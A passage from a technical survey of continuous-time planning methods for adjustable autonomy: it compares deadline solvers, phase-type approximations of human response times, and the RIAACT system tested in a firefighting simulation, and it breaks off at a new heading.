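In each interval, the basic method finds the slope of $f$ at the end nearest the deadline and assumes that the slope and the best action stay the same throughout. Fearnley and colleagues use the resulting straight lines to calculate how the slope changes within the interval, which gives a more accurate quadratic approximation. Repeating the calculation gives cubic and then quartic pieces. For the case above, the worst-case number of intervals drops from a billion to 81,650, then 3,219, then 605.

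The improved method also lets the action switch inside an interval. In one example, action $a$ leads straight to the goal at a rate of 0.05, while action $b$ leads to an intermediate state at a rate of 0.2. So action $b$ is better when the chance of reaching the goal in time from the intermediate state is above 0.25. With intervals of 0.1, the lines for the two actions cross at about 1.121, close to the true switching time of 1.123.

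But the curves can break into more pieces with each refinement. For the cubic approximation, Fearnley and colleagues prove that in the worst case each piece of the previous approximation becomes $1.5\,|L|\,|\Sigma|^2$ pieces, where $|L|$ is the number of states and $|\Sigma|$ the number of actions. With 50 states and two actions, that is 300 pieces. They doubted that real problems come close to this limit, and their tests support this view. The cubic method found at most two switches in a standard benchmark and 684 in a game with two chains of 100 states, which was designed to produce many. On the standard benchmark, it took 0.14 seconds to reach a precision of $10^{-8}$, while an existing program took 475 seconds.

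Switches between actions are usually rare, so a solver can also choose its time points as it runs. Butkova and Fox try to divide time only where the best action changes, and report an improvement on earlier algorithms. *A Lyapunov Approach for Time Bounded Reachability of CTMCs and CTMDPs* (2019) instead reduces the number of variables in the model, with an error bound that tightens when the policy holds each action for longer. Fixing a minimum holding time can rule out the optimal policy, and would give a handover planner less freedom to choose the take-back time.

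Butkova and colleagues' algorithm, Unif+, does not use time steps. It applies uniformisation, adding self-transitions until every state has the same total rate, so the number of transitions so far indicates roughly how much time has passed. One calculation uses only this count to choose actions and gives a lower bound on the best probability. A second also uses the total number of transitions that will occur before the deadline, which would not be available to a real policy in advance, and gives an upper bound. If the bounds are too far apart, the algorithm doubles the rate and repeats both calculations.

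Counting transitions measures elapsed time more precisely when the transition rate is higher. Five transitions at a rate of 0.5 per minute take 10 minutes on average, with a standard deviation of about 4.5 minutes. A hundred transitions at a rate of 10 per minute also take 10 minutes on average, but with a standard deviation of 1 minute. The algorithm has no time slices, but greater precision still requires more computation. Halving the standard deviation takes four times as many transitions, and each one adds a round of calculation over the whole model.

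In 2015 Butkova and colleagues compared five algorithms on seven families of models, in about 2,350 configurations with a 15-minute limit for each run. The largest model, a cluster of workstations that fail and get repaired, had almost 2.4 million states. On the workstation cluster, Unif+ was fastest in all 32 cases that allowed the policy to change its action while waiting. On models of a disk drive's power management, an algorithm with adaptive time steps was fastest 24 times and Unif+ 14 times. Run time grew roughly in proportion to the deadline and the number of states, and exponentially with the number of digits of precision. No measurable feature of a model predicted which algorithm would be fastest, so the researchers suggested running several in parallel and taking the first answer.

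### Comparing the solvers

| Method | Response times allowed | Accuracy | What it stores | What drives run time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed-step MDP | any, after conversion to steps | best plan for its own time points | one value per state and time point | number of steps, or its square if actions have random durations |
| Boyan and Littman | a finite list, which may depend on the clock | exact | linear pieces | number of pieces and sweeps |
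| Li and Littman | histogram-like densities | within a chosen tolerance | constant pieces | tolerance, and how much values change over time |
| Neuhäußer and Zhang | exponential | within a chosen error | values for one step at a time, plus the policy | (rate × deadline)² ÷ error |
| Fearnley and colleagues | exponential | within a chosen error | polynomial pieces, plus the policy | number of intervals and switches |
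| Butkova and colleagues | exponential | between calculated bounds | memory in proportion to model size | rate × deadline, and precision |

Only Boyan and Littman's solver is exact, and only for its restricted inputs. An exact method for exponential waiting times is much harder to obtain, because finding the switching times requires solving equations that contain exponentials. *On Decidability of Time-bounded Reachability in CTMDPs* (Majumdar et al., 2020) shows that an algorithm can decide exact questions about time-bounded reachability if Schanuel's conjecture, an unproven statement in number theory, is true. The difficulty of obtaining an exact method hardly matters for a handover planner, because the operator's response rate is only an estimate.

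### Recent work on uncertain rates

*Verification of Parametric Markov Automata under Time-bounded Reachability* (van de Glind, Volk and Willemse, June 2026) presents a solver that lets the designer give a range for a rate instead of a single value. A Markov automaton separates states in which the agent chooses immediately from states in which the process waits for an exponentially distributed time. The solver can check whether one policy meets a target for every rate in the range. For example, a designer could ask whether one policy gives at least a 0.95 probability of a decision before the deadline for every mean operator response time between three and eight minutes.

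The method still divides time into steps, with a slightly tighter error bound than Neuhäußer and Zhang's. In a benchmark with 187 states, reducing the permitted error tenfold made the calculation take about ten times as long. Raising the top of the range for the uncertain rate from 2 to 20 increased the time from 0.12 to 12.5 seconds, about a hundredfold, as expected from the squared term in the bound.

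Most checks of a single range finished within a second on Markov automata with up to 1,675 states. It took much longer to divide a range into rates that meet the target and rates that do not. In a job-processing benchmark with only 117 states, the solver had classified all but 0.7% of the range after 15 minutes. The new solver ran out of time on two models without any choice of action, where PRISM-PSY, an older tool that does not need to discretise time, classified 99.9% of the range in 67 and 20 seconds.

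Van de Glind and colleagues have published their code, which uses the model checker Storm, and they name Modest and IMCA as other tools that can analyse Markov automata. A designer can therefore use existing software if the operator's response time is exponentially distributed. For other distributions, the designer first has to rewrite the response time as a combination of exponential stages.

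## Replacing action durations with exponential phases

If an operator's response time is exponentially distributed, the planner doesn't need to track how long the operator has been silent. This reduces the number of states in the earlier example with a 20-second deadline from 140,700 to 1,400.

However, people's response times are rarely exponential. With an exponential response time that averages three minutes, the chance of an answer is 28% in the first minute and, if none has come yet, 28% in each later minute. A person who has to read the request and think about it will seldom answer in the first minute, and after three minutes is probably close to finishing.

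A planner can keep most of the convenience by splitting the response time into a chain of phases, each with an exponential duration. The state then records the current phase instead of the elapsed time. The total time to pass through the chain has a phase-type distribution.

### Erlang and Coxian chains

An Erlang chain has $n$ phases in a row, all with the same rate $\lambda$. Its total time has mean $n/\lambda$ and standard deviation $\sqrt n/\lambda$. If an operator's response time is modeled with nine phases at a rate of 3 per minute, the mean is three minutes and the standard deviation is one minute. The chance of an answer in the first minute is 0.4%. If the operator hasn't answered after three minutes, the chance of an answer in the next minute is 66%.

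In a Coxian chain, each phase can have its own rate, and after any phase the process may skip the remaining ones. This allows durations that vary more than an exponential with the same mean. Suppose an operator's first phase lasts one minute on average. Nine times in ten it ends with an answer, and otherwise the operator enters a second phase that lasts ten minutes on average. The mean response time is two minutes, but the standard deviation is about 4.5 minutes.

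*Verification and Planning for Stochastic Processes with Asynchronous Events* (Younes, 2005) describes two ways to fit a chain to a known distribution. The quicker one uses a formula to match the mean and standard deviation. For a mean of 9 and a standard deviation of 5, the formula gives four phases with a rate of 0.42 and a 7.5% chance of finishing after the first phase.

The other method adjusts the rates repeatedly until the chain's density resembles the original as closely as possible. It takes longer than matching the mean and standard deviation, especially with many phases, but matching those two values does not guarantee a good fit. Younes measured the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero for a perfect fit, for a duration that is uniform between 0 and 1. The divergence was 0.307 for a single phase with the right mean and slightly worse, at 0.318, for three phases with the right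 mean and standard deviation. It was 0.099 for eight phases fitted to the shape.

### Uniformisation

The phases of different actions usually have different rates, while many solvers need a single rate. Uniformisation rewrites the process so that every state has the same rate, in three steps:

1. Choose a rate $\lambda$ at least as high as the highest exit rate $E(s,a)$ in the model. The process now "ticks" at this rate in every state.
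2. At each tick, let the process move from $s$ to another state $s'$ with probability $R(s,a,s')/\lambda$.
3. Give the remaining probability to a self-transition, which leaves the process where it is:

$$P(s\mid s,a)=1-\frac{E(s,a)}{\lambda}$$

Ticks come at rate $\lambda$, and each tick ends the wait with probability $E(s,a)/\lambda$. The wait is therefore still exponential with rate $E(s,a)$, so the process behaves as before.

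For example, Marecki, Koenig and Tambe (2007), in *A Fast Analytical Algorithm for Solving Markov Decision Processes with Real-Valued Resources*, approximate a normal duration by three phases with rates of 1.45, 1.42 and 1.43. With a common rate of 1.45, the middle phase transitions to itself with probability 0.02 and the last phase does so with probability 0.01.

If an action cannot be interrupted, the agent must continue it after a self-transition. If the model instead returns the agent to a state where it can choose again, the agent can interrupt the action in the model but not in reality.

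### From overlapping events to an MDP

*Solving generalized semi-Markov decision processes using continuous phase-type distributions* (Younes and Simmons, 2004) uses phases for problems in which several events are under way at once. In one example, an administrator looks after a network of computers that crash at random, with reboot times uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 time units. If another computer crashes 0.5 units into a reboot, the remaining reboot time is between 0 and 0.5. A standard semi-MDP cannot represent this, because it starts a new duration whenever the state changes. An operator's response time also continues through other events, such as another attendee arriving at the meeting.

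The method replaces each event that has a non-exponential duration with a series of exponential phases, and adds the event's current phase number to the state. When the last phase ends, the event happens and its phase returns to 1. The phase also returns to 1 if something else makes the event impossible, for example when the agent withdraws a question. The result is a CTMDP, which a standard solver can handle directly or after uniformisation.

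In this model, the agent acts by switching actions on and off, so it can change its decision during a wait. Younes shows the benefit in a maintenance problem. A machine earns 1 per unit of time while it works, 0.5 during a service and nothing after it fails. A service takes 1 unit of time on average, but replacing a failed machine takes 100. Failure becomes more likely as the machine ages, so the foreman should let a newly serviced machine run for a while before calling for the next service. A standard semi-MDP allows only two policies, calling for service immediately or never. With phases, the foreman can wait until the machine reaches a later phase, and in Younes's experiments adding phases often increased the value of the policy. An agent that waits for an operator before taking back control faces a similar timing decision.

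The method does not cover fixed deadlines, because a deadline is a duration with no variation, which exponential phases cannot reproduce exactly. Younes instead discounts rewards, counting a reward at time $t$ as $e^{-\alpha t}$ of its full value. This is equivalent to a task that ends at a random, exponentially distributed time, so it does not model a fixed deadline such as a meeting at 3 o'clock.

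### The CPH solver

Marecki and colleagues combined phases with a continuous clock, so that the value of each discrete state is a function of the time left before the deadline. Their solver, CPH, fits phases to the durations and applies uniformisation, after which every duration is exponential with the same rate $\lambda$. It then calculates value functions by value iteration, allowing one more action in each round.

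Unlike the functions in the piecewise-linear solvers, these do not need simplified durations or repeated approximation, because with exponential durations they stay in one family. After $n$ rounds, each piece of a value function has the form

$$V(t)=c_1-e^{-\lambda t}\Big(c_2+c_3\,\lambda t+\dots+c_{n+1}\frac{(\lambda t)^{n-1}}{(n-1)!}\Big)$$

where $t$ is the time left. CPH stores only the list of coefficients $[c_1,c_2,\dots,c_{n+1}]$. Adding a reward changes $c_1$. Averaging over an exponential duration, which would normally require an integral, just repeats the first coefficient: $[k_1,k_2,\dots,k_n]$ becomes $[k_1,k_1,k_2,\dots,k_n]$. If the function has several pieces, CPH also corrects one coefficient in each later piece.

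For example, in the researchers' test problem, a Mars rover has 4 time units left, and each action's duration is exponentially distributed with a mean of 1. Returning to base earns a reward of 6 and ends the task. The rover can first collect rocks at up to three sites, which earn 4, 2 and 1, but it earns nothing for an action unfinished at the deadline.

Before any action, the list for the base is $[0]$. Adding the reward for returning gives $[6]$, and averaging over the duration gives $[6,6]$, so returning immediately is worth $6-6e^{-t}$. Visiting the first site before returning adds 4 to the first coefficient, which gives $[10,6]$. Averaging again gives $[10,10,6]$, so visiting the site and then returning is worth $10-e^{-t}(10+6t)$.

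With 2 units of time left, returning immediately is worth 5.19 and visiting the site first is worth 7.02. With 0.5 left, returning immediately is worth more, at 2.36 compared with 2.12. The two values are equal at about 0.76, so with less time than that the rover should go straight back. CPH finds such crossing points by bisection, repeatedly halving an interval that contains the crossing. In a handover, the same calculation would find the latest time at which asking the operator is worthwhile.

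#### What the error bound covers

Uniformisation adds self-transitions, so there is no fixed limit on how many ticks can occur before the deadline. CPH has to stop after a finite number of rounds, and the main theorem of Marecki and colleagues bounds the resulting error. If $\Delta$ is the time to the deadline and $R_{\max}$ is the largest reward, an error of at most $\varepsilon$ is guaranteed after

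$$n\ge\frac{\ln\big(\varepsilon/[R_{\max}(e^{\lambda\Delta}-1)]\big)}{\ln(1-e^{-\lambda\Delta})}$$

rounds. For the rover's rate, deadline and largest reward, an error of 0.13 requires 423 rounds. The actual rover problem needs only four, because no plan has more than four actions. Even for other problems with the same three numbers, nine rounds are enough if we calculate the chance of further actions directly from the Poisson distribution. The researchers also observed that CPH converged much faster than the theorem suggests. Since the bound grows exponentially with $\lambda\Delta$, it is of little practical use for long chains with high rates.

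The theorem leaves out the errors from fitting the phases and from locating the crossings. Bisection can make the crossing error very small. The fitting error depends on the durations and may be large, so the guarantee applies to the model with phases rather than to the original problem.

#### Run times

Marecki and colleagues compared CPH with Li and Littman's lazy approximation, then the leading solver with a quality guarantee. When the rover's action durations were exponential, CPH took 2 milliseconds to find a policy within 1% of the best, while lazy approximation took 1,000. When durations followed a Weibull distribution, which is common in models of equipment failure, CPH used five phases and took 149 milliseconds, while lazy approximation took 4,471. With normal durations, CPH was again more than ten times faster when the permitted error was small.

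These times are from 2007 and are only of historical interest. The test problem had five discrete states, and the 500-fold speedup came from the version in which CPH had nothing to fit. The researchers left larger problems to future work. They note that the number of pieces can grow exponentially with the number of rounds, although in practice they kept it small by merging short intervals.

Marecki and Tambe's *Towards Faster Planning with Continuous Resources in Stochastic Domains* (2008) presents a later solver that searches forward from the start and spends less effort on situations the agent is unlikely to reach. In their experiments, it outperformed other algorithms when planning time was short, and a hybrid version considerably sped up a leading solver.

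### Predictable durations need many phases

In an Erlang chain with mean $m$, each of the $n$ phases has a mean and standard deviation of $m/n$. The variances add up to $n(m/n)^2=m^2/n$, so the standard deviation of the total is $m/\sqrt n$. Aldous and Shepp proved in *The least variable phase type distribution is erlang* (1987) that no chain of $n$ exponential phases with mean $m$ has a smaller standard deviation, even if it has loops or branches. To match a standard deviation of $\sigma$, a designer therefore needs at least $(m/\sigma)^2$ phases.

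| Response time (minutes) | Standard deviation | Lowest possible with three phases | Phases needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean 9 | 5 | 5.20 | 4 |
| Mean 3 | 1 | 1.73 | 9 |
| Uniform between 2 and 4 | 0.58 | 1.73 | 27 |
| Mean 12 | 2 | 6.93 | 36 |
| Always exactly 3 | 0 | 1.73 | no finite number |

RIAACT used three phases, which come close enough in the first row but produce durations that vary far too much in the others. Marecki and colleagues also give an example of a three-phase chain, meant to approximate a normal duration with a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1, but the rates they print give a standard deviation of about 1.21. Four phases would match both the mean and the standard deviation.

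O'Cinneide (1991) strengthened the result in *Phase-Type Distributions and Majorization*, showing that among all chains with the same mean and number of phases, the Erlang chain gives the lowest expected cost for any wait cost that rises at a constant or increasing rate. With the running example's wait cost of $e^{0.3t}-1$ and an operator who takes three minutes on average, waiting costs 1.58 with a nine-phase Erlang chain and 1.92 with a three-phase one. If the operator's true standard deviation is one minute, a planner with three phases will therefore overestimate the cost of asking, whatever rates and branches the designer chooses.

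Predictable durations thus bring back the large state space that phases were supposed to avoid. In the 20-second example, using 36 phases for one operator's response would raise the number of states from 1,400 to as many as 50,400, which is still fewer than the 140,700 needed to track elapsed time. With two such operators, the planner must track both phases, which raises the maximum to 1.8 million states.

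Adding phases also raises the rates. For a response with a mean of 12 minutes, each phase has a rate of 0.25 per minute in a three-phase chain and 3 per minute in a 36-phase chain. With a 20-minute deadline and a permitted error of 0.01, the bound of Neuhäußer and Zhang requires 1,250 time steps for the three-phase chain and 180,000 for the 36-phase chain. Boyan and Littman's solver is a better choice for an action that always takes exactly three minutes, because a single fixed duration is its simplest possible input.

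### Phases are invisible when the agent acts

A phase is part of the planner's model and need not correspond to anything in the operator's mind. The agent can observe only whether an answer has arrived, but an MDP policy can depend on everything in the state, including the phase. This does no harm if the agent can make decisions only when an action ends, as in CPH, because it then makes none during a phase. It is a problem if the agent can take back control while it waits, because the policy could then depend on a phase the agent can't observe.

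The operator described earlier usually answers within a minute or two but sometimes drifts into a slow phase. The operator's answer is worth 10 and the agent's decision 4, as before, but the wait cost is now 1 per minute. In the slow phase, answers come at a rate of 0.1 per minute, and each is worth 6 more than the agent's decision. Waiting therefore gains an average of 0.6 per minute, which is less than the wait cost, so the agent should take control back as soon as the operator drifts. This policy has a value of 8.40 in the MDP, but the agent cannot carry it out because it does not observe when the operator drifts.

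In Younes and Simmons's method, the agent simulates the phases. It draws a random time for the first phase, and if the event has not happened by then, it acts as though the next phase has begun. This is quick and needs no extra planning, but the random times do not depend on what the operator is doing. In the example, the agent would sometimes take control back after a few seconds, when an answer was probably about to arrive, and sometimes wait far too long.

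Younes (2005), in *Planning and execution with phase transitions*, instead treats the phase as a hidden state. The agent calculates the probability of each phase from the time since its request. The probability that the operator has drifted is 14% after one silent minute, 61% after three and 92% after 5.1 minutes, the best time for the agent to take control back.

Younes chooses actions from this belief with QMDP, an approximation that assumes all uncertainty will disappear after the next action. The agent waits too long to take back control because it acts as if the next update will reveal whether the operator has drifted. More frequent updates lengthen the wait, from 7.7 minutes with an update every six seconds to 9.7 minutes with one every second. The loss from waiting is small here because few requests remain unanswered for so long.

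| How the agent handles the phase | When it takes control back | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| Sees the phase, as the MDP assumes | when the operator drifts | 8.40 |
| Keeps a belief and uses the best take-back time | after 5.1 minutes | 8.24 |
| Keeps a belief and uses QMDP, updated every six seconds | after 7.7 minutes | 8.20 |
| Ignores the phase and waits indefinitely | never | 8.00 |
| Simulates the phase | at a random time, 10 minutes on average | 7.82 |

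Simulating the phases does worse here than ignoring them. A designer should therefore never report the MDP's value as the expected performance, and should instead test the policy separately in a simulation that draws response times from the original distribution and hides the phases from the agent.

With a single request, the belief depends only on the elapsed time, so the designer can replace the policy with a take-back time and find the best time by simulation. With several requests outstanding, the agent needs a belief over every combination of their phases. Younes's thesis warns that updating such a belief may take a lot of computation, and that an agent that updates it infrequently may miss an important change.

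### Checking the number of phases

The planner should first compare the tail of the fitted distribution with the data near the deadline, since a late answer has no value. For the duration that is uniform between 0 and 1, the three-phase Erlang chain gives a 6% chance that the action is still unfinished after 1 unit, when the true chance is zero. A planner with a deadline at 1 would therefore overestimate the risk of missing it.

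The other check is to add phases until the handover time stops changing. In an example with invented numbers, the operator's response time is lognormal, and so skewed towards long waits, with a mean of three minutes and a standard deviation of one minute. Waiting carries no penalty, but a decision is worth nothing after the deadline, and the agent cannot withdraw a question. Asking is worth 10 times the chance of an answer in time, and deciding immediately is worth 4, so the agent should ask if that chance is above 40%. The table uses Erlang chains with the same mean.

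| Phases | Standard deviation | Chance of no answer after 5 minutes | Least time left at which the agent asks (minutes) | True value of asking then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.00 | 18.9% | 1.53 | 0.28 |
| 3 | 1.73 | 12.5% | 2.28 | 2.49 |
| 6 | 1.22 | 6.7% | 2.55 | 3.65 |
| 9 | 1.00 | 3.7% | 2.65 | 4.13 |
| True distribution | 1.00 | 4.1% | 2.62 | 4.00 |

With one phase, the agent still asks the operator when only 1.53 minutes remain, although the answer will almost certainly come too late. With nine phases, the handover time is within two seconds of the correct time.

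After adding phases, the designer has to refit the chain so that the mean and standard deviation stay at their estimated values. Simply lengthening the Erlang chain beyond nine phases would make the operator too predictable. With 36 phases, the standard deviation would fall to half a minute and the handover time would move to 2.85 minutes.

The fit can be poor far from the mean even when the handover time has converged, but this matters only if a missed deadline would be disastrous. For example, the nine-phase chain gives a 0.015% chance that the operator is still silent after eight minutes, while the true chance is 0.07%, about five times as high.

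The data also limit how many phases are useful. If the designer has logged 30 responses with a standard deviation of one minute, the standard error of the mean is about 0.18 minutes. An error of that size moves the handover time by roughly 0.16 minutes, while improving on the nine-phase fit could gain only 0.03 minutes.

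## A complete system in a fire-response simulation

RIAACT ("Resolving Inconsistencies in Adjustable Autonomy in Continuous Time") combines a TMDP with exponential phases and the CPH solver. Its developers built it for DEFACTO, a simulator that trains incident commanders, the officers in charge of firefighting at a large emergency. *The DEFACTO System* (Schurr, Marecki and colleagues, 2005) describes a simulation in which each fire engine has a software agent. The agent can choose a fire to fight or pass that choice to the commander, who assigns engines on a map of the city. Fires spread to neighbouring buildings unless the engines contain them quickly. The Los Angeles County Fire Department used DEFACTO to help train new recruits, according to Campus Technology's *USC Computer Science Grad Thesis Helps Train Firefighters* (2007).

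The idea for RIAACT came from early tests with people. Three volunteers each completed 27 runs of 15 minutes, with 4, 6 or 10 fire engines and three ways of sharing the decisions. With ten engines, the agents saved more buildings alone than with two of the three volunteers, whichever way they shared the decisions. Two volunteers also did worse with six engines than with four when they shared decisions with the agents. In most of these cases, they gave about as many orders as they had with four engines but sent fewer engines to each fire, which made the fires harder to put out.

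The results from three volunteers show that people can make a team perform worse, but the sample is too small to show how often this happens. Earlier planners accounted for imperfect human decisions by assigning them an average quality, but the agents still carried out every decision without objecting. RIAACT lets the agents object and includes the time needed to resolve the disagreement in its plans.

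### Seven states and four actions

In RIAACT, a decision is always in one of seven states:

- the agents have control;
- the human has control;
- the agents have decided and the human agrees;
- the agents have decided and the human disagrees;
- the human has decided and the agents agree;
- the human has decided and the agents disagree;
- the team has carried out the decision.

The agents disagree with a human decision only if they expect it to reduce the team's reward substantially. If they know too little to judge the decision, they treat it as agreed.

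The model has four actions. "Transfer" passes control between the agents and the human. "Decide" leads to agreement or disagreement, each with probability 0.5 in the tests. "Resolve" turns a disagreement into an agreement, and "execute" carries out the decision. The team earns its reward only if it finishes executing before the deadline. The model specifies how long resolving a disagreement takes and what it gains, but not how the two sides do it.

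A separate planner for each engine would have to predict what all the others might do, which takes a lot of computation. Schurr and colleagues avoid this by having one agent compute the policy and send it to the others as a shared team plan. If any agent objects to a decision, the whole team commits to resolving the disagreement, so two agents never start separate discussions with the human about the same problem. An agent that learns that the disagreement is settled, or that the team cannot settle it, tells the others.

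The developers measured rewards in buildings saved, out of ten that could catch fire.

| Input | Value |
|---|---|
| Agents' decision, human agrees | 6 |
| Agents' decision, human disagrees | 5 |
| Human's decision, agents agree | 10 |
| Human's decision, agents disagree | 7.5 |
| Time to transfer control, for the agents to decide, or to execute | exponential, mean 0.5 seconds |
| Time for the human to decide | normal, mean 3 seconds, standard deviation 1 |
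| Time to resolve a disagreement | normal, mean 9 seconds, standard deviation 5 |

The value of 10 comes from the 2009 paper, *Improving adjustable autonomy strategies for time critical domains*. The 2008 paper gives 6, which must be a misprint. If an agreed human decision were worth 6 and a disputed one 7.5, the agents would gain nothing by resolving a disagreement with the human, yet under the 2008 policy they do so when there is enough time.

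### Reading the policy

On average, a human decision is worth 8.75 and an agent decision 5.5, so the agents should hand over the decision when there is plenty of time. In the published policy, they do so until 3.9 seconds before the deadline and decide for themselves after that. When the human already has control, the switch comes slightly later, at the 3.6 seconds described earlier, because the human can start deciding without waiting for a transfer.

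If we recompute these times from the inputs with exact normal durations, the two switches fall at about 4.1 and 3.8 seconds, so the published policy relies on the human for about 0.2 seconds too long. The three-phase approximation may account for part of the difference. The error affects only decisions that arise in that interval, where it loses up to about 0.6 of a building. With the misprinted reward of 6, the second switch would come at about 4.5 seconds, much further from the published time.

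The policy for disagreements depends on how likely the team is to resolve them in time. When the human disagrees with a decision the agents have made, executing it immediately is worth 5, while resolving the disagreement first is worth 6 if the team finishes before the deadline and nothing otherwise. Resolving is therefore better only if the chance of finishing in time is above 5/6. Given the inputs, the chance reaches 5/6 with about 14.4 seconds left, close to the 14.8 seconds that Schurr and colleagues report. For a disputed human decision, the chance has to be above 7.5/10, which requires about 12.9 seconds.

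These times are long for a choice that gains one building in the first case and 2.5 in the second. The reason is that the 2008 planner could not stop a resolution once it had started. If the discussion ran past the deadline, the team lost the decision it already had.

### How an action becomes interruptible

In 2009, Schurr, Marecki and Tambe removed this restriction with an interruptible-action TMDP. It turns each phase of an unfinished action into a state in which the agent can either continue to the next phase or abandon the action and choose another. In a disagreement, the agent chooses in each phase whether to continue the discussion or execute the decision already made. It is better to continue when there is plenty of time and to execute close to the deadline. For each phase, the solver finds when the agent should switch from discussing to executing.

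Since the agent cannot observe the phases, RIAACT estimates the current one by simulation. Suppose a resolution has three phases that each last three seconds on average. If we simulated the chain many times and kept only the runs still unfinished after three seconds, about 40% would be in the first phase, 40% in the second and 20% in the third. After six seconds, the shares would be about 20%, 40% and 40%. A resolution that has lasted six seconds is therefore more likely to be near its end than one that has lasted three, and the agent can take this into account when deciding whether to stop.

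When the agents can interrupt a discussion, the policy allows them to start resolving a disagreement over their own decision with only 5.2 seconds left, compared with 14.8 without interruption. The chance of settling it in that time is below one in five. If the agents had to finish the discussion, starting it would be worth at most 1.2 buildings, against 5 for executing the decision immediately. Because they can abandon the discussion and still execute their original decision, they risk very little by trying.

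### The tests in DEFACTO

The 2008 tests used six fire engines and a simulated human, so that the researchers could repeat each setting 50 times. Each run began just after the human made a decision that the agents objected to. The fires would spread out of control 8.7 seconds later. RIAACT chose between resolving the disagreement and executing the human's decision. The researchers compared it with two fixed rules, which were to always accept the decision or always reject it. They assumed a 50% chance that the objection was useful and tried five distributions for the time needed to resolve the disagreement.

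The following table shows the model's predictions for these five settings, using the rewards above. Accepting the decision immediately is worth 7.5 in every row. The calculation assumes that the agents can break off a discussion without penalty, and sets any negative durations from the normal distribution to zero.

| Time to resolve: mean and standard deviation (seconds) | Chance of finishing by the deadline | Value of resolving without stopping | Best time to give up (seconds after starting) | Value of resolving with stopping |
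|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 1 | over 99% | 10.0 | rarely needed | 10.0 |
| 6 and 4 | 71% | 7.1 | 7.1 | 8.9 |
| 9 and 5 | 44% | 4.4 | 6.7 | 8.2 |
| 12 and 6 | 26% | 2.6 | 6.3 | 7.9 |
| 12 and 2 | 3% | 0.3 | should not start | 7.5 |

Schurr and colleagues report that RIAACT saved more buildings than either fixed rule, and that this advantage shrank as resolutions took longer. The advantage was smallest in the last setting but still statistically significant (p = 0.016).

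This is difficult to reconcile with the inputs. The 2008 planner could not interrupt a resolution, so in the last three settings it should clearly have accepted the human's decision at once. It would then have matched the rule of always accepting and could have beaten it only by chance. Either the planner in these tests used different inputs or it had some ability that the paper does not describe. The model predicts a large gain without interruption only in the first setting, where resolutions are quick and almost always finish in time.

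#### Results with interruption

The 2009 tests added interruption, which in one setting saved 3.2 more buildings on average, a large effect when at most ten can burn. But in the table, interruption adds at most 1.4 buildings for a planner that would otherwise choose correctly between accepting and resolving. The comparison was therefore probably with a team that started a resolution and had to continue past the deadline. If so, the result shows how much harm an unstoppable action can do, but overstates how much interruption would help a planner that knew when to avoid such actions.

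Another test measured how much the stopping time mattered. Stopping at 4.8 seconds saved 8.7 buildings on average, while stopping at 6 seconds saved 8.2. A planner with two-second steps could stop at 4 or 6 seconds but not at 4.8, so it could plausibly save about half a building fewer here. One-second steps would let it stop at 5 seconds, much closer to 4.8. The test therefore supports precise timing, which a designer can also get from shorter steps.

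A difference of half a building may also be due to chance. Suppose the number of buildings saved varies from run to run with a standard deviation of 2. With 50 runs per stopping time, the 95% margin of error for the difference between two averages would be about 0.8. Detecting a true difference of 0.5 in four out of five experiments would take about 250 runs per stopping time.

In one setting, where raising an objection was useful only 30% of the time, RIAACT saved fewer buildings than the rule of always accepting the human's decision. A planner with a correct model cannot do worse than this rule on average, because accepting is one of its options. Unless the result was due to chance, the planner's model must have differed from the simulation, for instance by overestimating the benefit of an objection. A designer who uses RIAACT therefore needs to know how often the agents' objections are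 justified, as well as how long people take to deal with them.

### How far the evidence goes

These tests all used a simulated human whose response times came from a distribution given to the planner, so they don't show how well RIAACT works when the designer has to estimate those times from a log. Real people might also take longer to answer when they are busy, or become less willing to discuss a decision after several objections. The volunteers in the 2005 tests would have been much harder to plan for, since the quality of their orders changed with the number of engines.

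The model also assumes that the agents observe the state fully, so they know whether the human agrees with their decision and can recognise a human decision that is likely to do harm. In a real fire, a commander may know about trapped residents or a gas leak that the agents cannot see. The agents could then waste time objecting to a correct decision. RIAACT can represent this possibility only indirectly, through the average rewards for agreed and disputed decisions.

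Another weakness is that RIAACT approximated every normally distributed duration with three phases, although the predictable ones need far more. The effect is greatest in the last row of the table. A resolution with a mean of 12 seconds and a standard deviation of 2 has about a 5% chance of ending within 8.7 seconds, before allowing for the time to execute the decision. A chain of three equal phases with the same mean gives a 37% chance. An agent that can interrupt the discussion might therefore start one that has almost no chance of success.

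The 2008 tests also did not cover most of the policy, because every run began after the human had decided. They did not test when to hand over a decision or when to take it back. The switching times of 3.9 and 3.6 seconds come only from the planner's calculations.

#### The missing comparison with time steps

Schurr and colleagues chose a continuous clock because they expected coarse time steps to mistime actions and fine ones to make planning too slow. The test of stopping times partly supports the concern about coarse steps. But the 2009 paper doesn't test whether fine steps would be too slow, because it doesn't compare run times with a discretised planner.

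The number of states suggests that fine time steps were manageable for a problem of this size. The earlier 20-second example also had seven states besides the clock, and its version with 140,700 states could interrupt one action of any duration. Storing one eight-byte value per state takes about 1.1 megabytes. Such a planner needs no phases and can use the duration distribution directly. A continuous clock could still help when several actions overlap or the deadline is much longer, but the RIAACT tests did not include such problems.

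### Later work

No one seems to have independently replicated the RIAACT experiments. The nearest successor is an air traffic project that Schurr worked on with NASA researchers while at the research company Aptima. *A Testbed for Investigating Task Allocation Strategies between Air Traffic Controllers* (Schurr, Good and colleagues, 2010) describes a testbed in which a human ground controller and automated agents share tasks at Dallas/Fort Worth airport. The tasks include acknowledging an aircraft, giving it a taxi route and granting it permission to move.

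They considered MDPs and continuous-time scheduling, but first built a scheduler with fixed time steps. Its constraints were fairly easy to write down, and it could find the best schedule in a reasonable time. At each step, the program chooses who should work on which task, balancing the quality of the work against its cost, delays and the disruption of moving tasks between parties. In their example, four agents plan 15 minutes ahead in 15-second steps. Each step is longer than the whole 8.7-second deadline in the DEFACTO tests, so the right time step depends heavily on the task.

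The pilot study used experienced air traffic controllers, which is clearly better than using a simulated human. Its eight trials compared dynamic allocation with a simple rule that assigned tasks in rotation, and the researchers report a marked qualitative improvement with dynamic allocation. But since they built the discrete scheduler first, the pilot probably did not test a continuous-time planner. It also compared only two ways of assigning tasks, so it cannot show whether interruptible actions or a continuous clock are useful.

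More recent planners handle time differently. *DECAF* (Giacomuzzo, Terreran and colleagues, 2024) plans for a robot that assembles furniture with a person, and aims to finish as quickly as possible. Its discrete-event MDP lets the person and the robot start and finish actions at different moments. The person follows their own preferences, and the robot chooses its next action in response. This deals with overlapping actions, one of the difficulties that led others to use phases. However, *DECAF* does not build on RIAACT, and its robot has no authority over the person's decisions that it could hand over or take back.

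### A fair comparison

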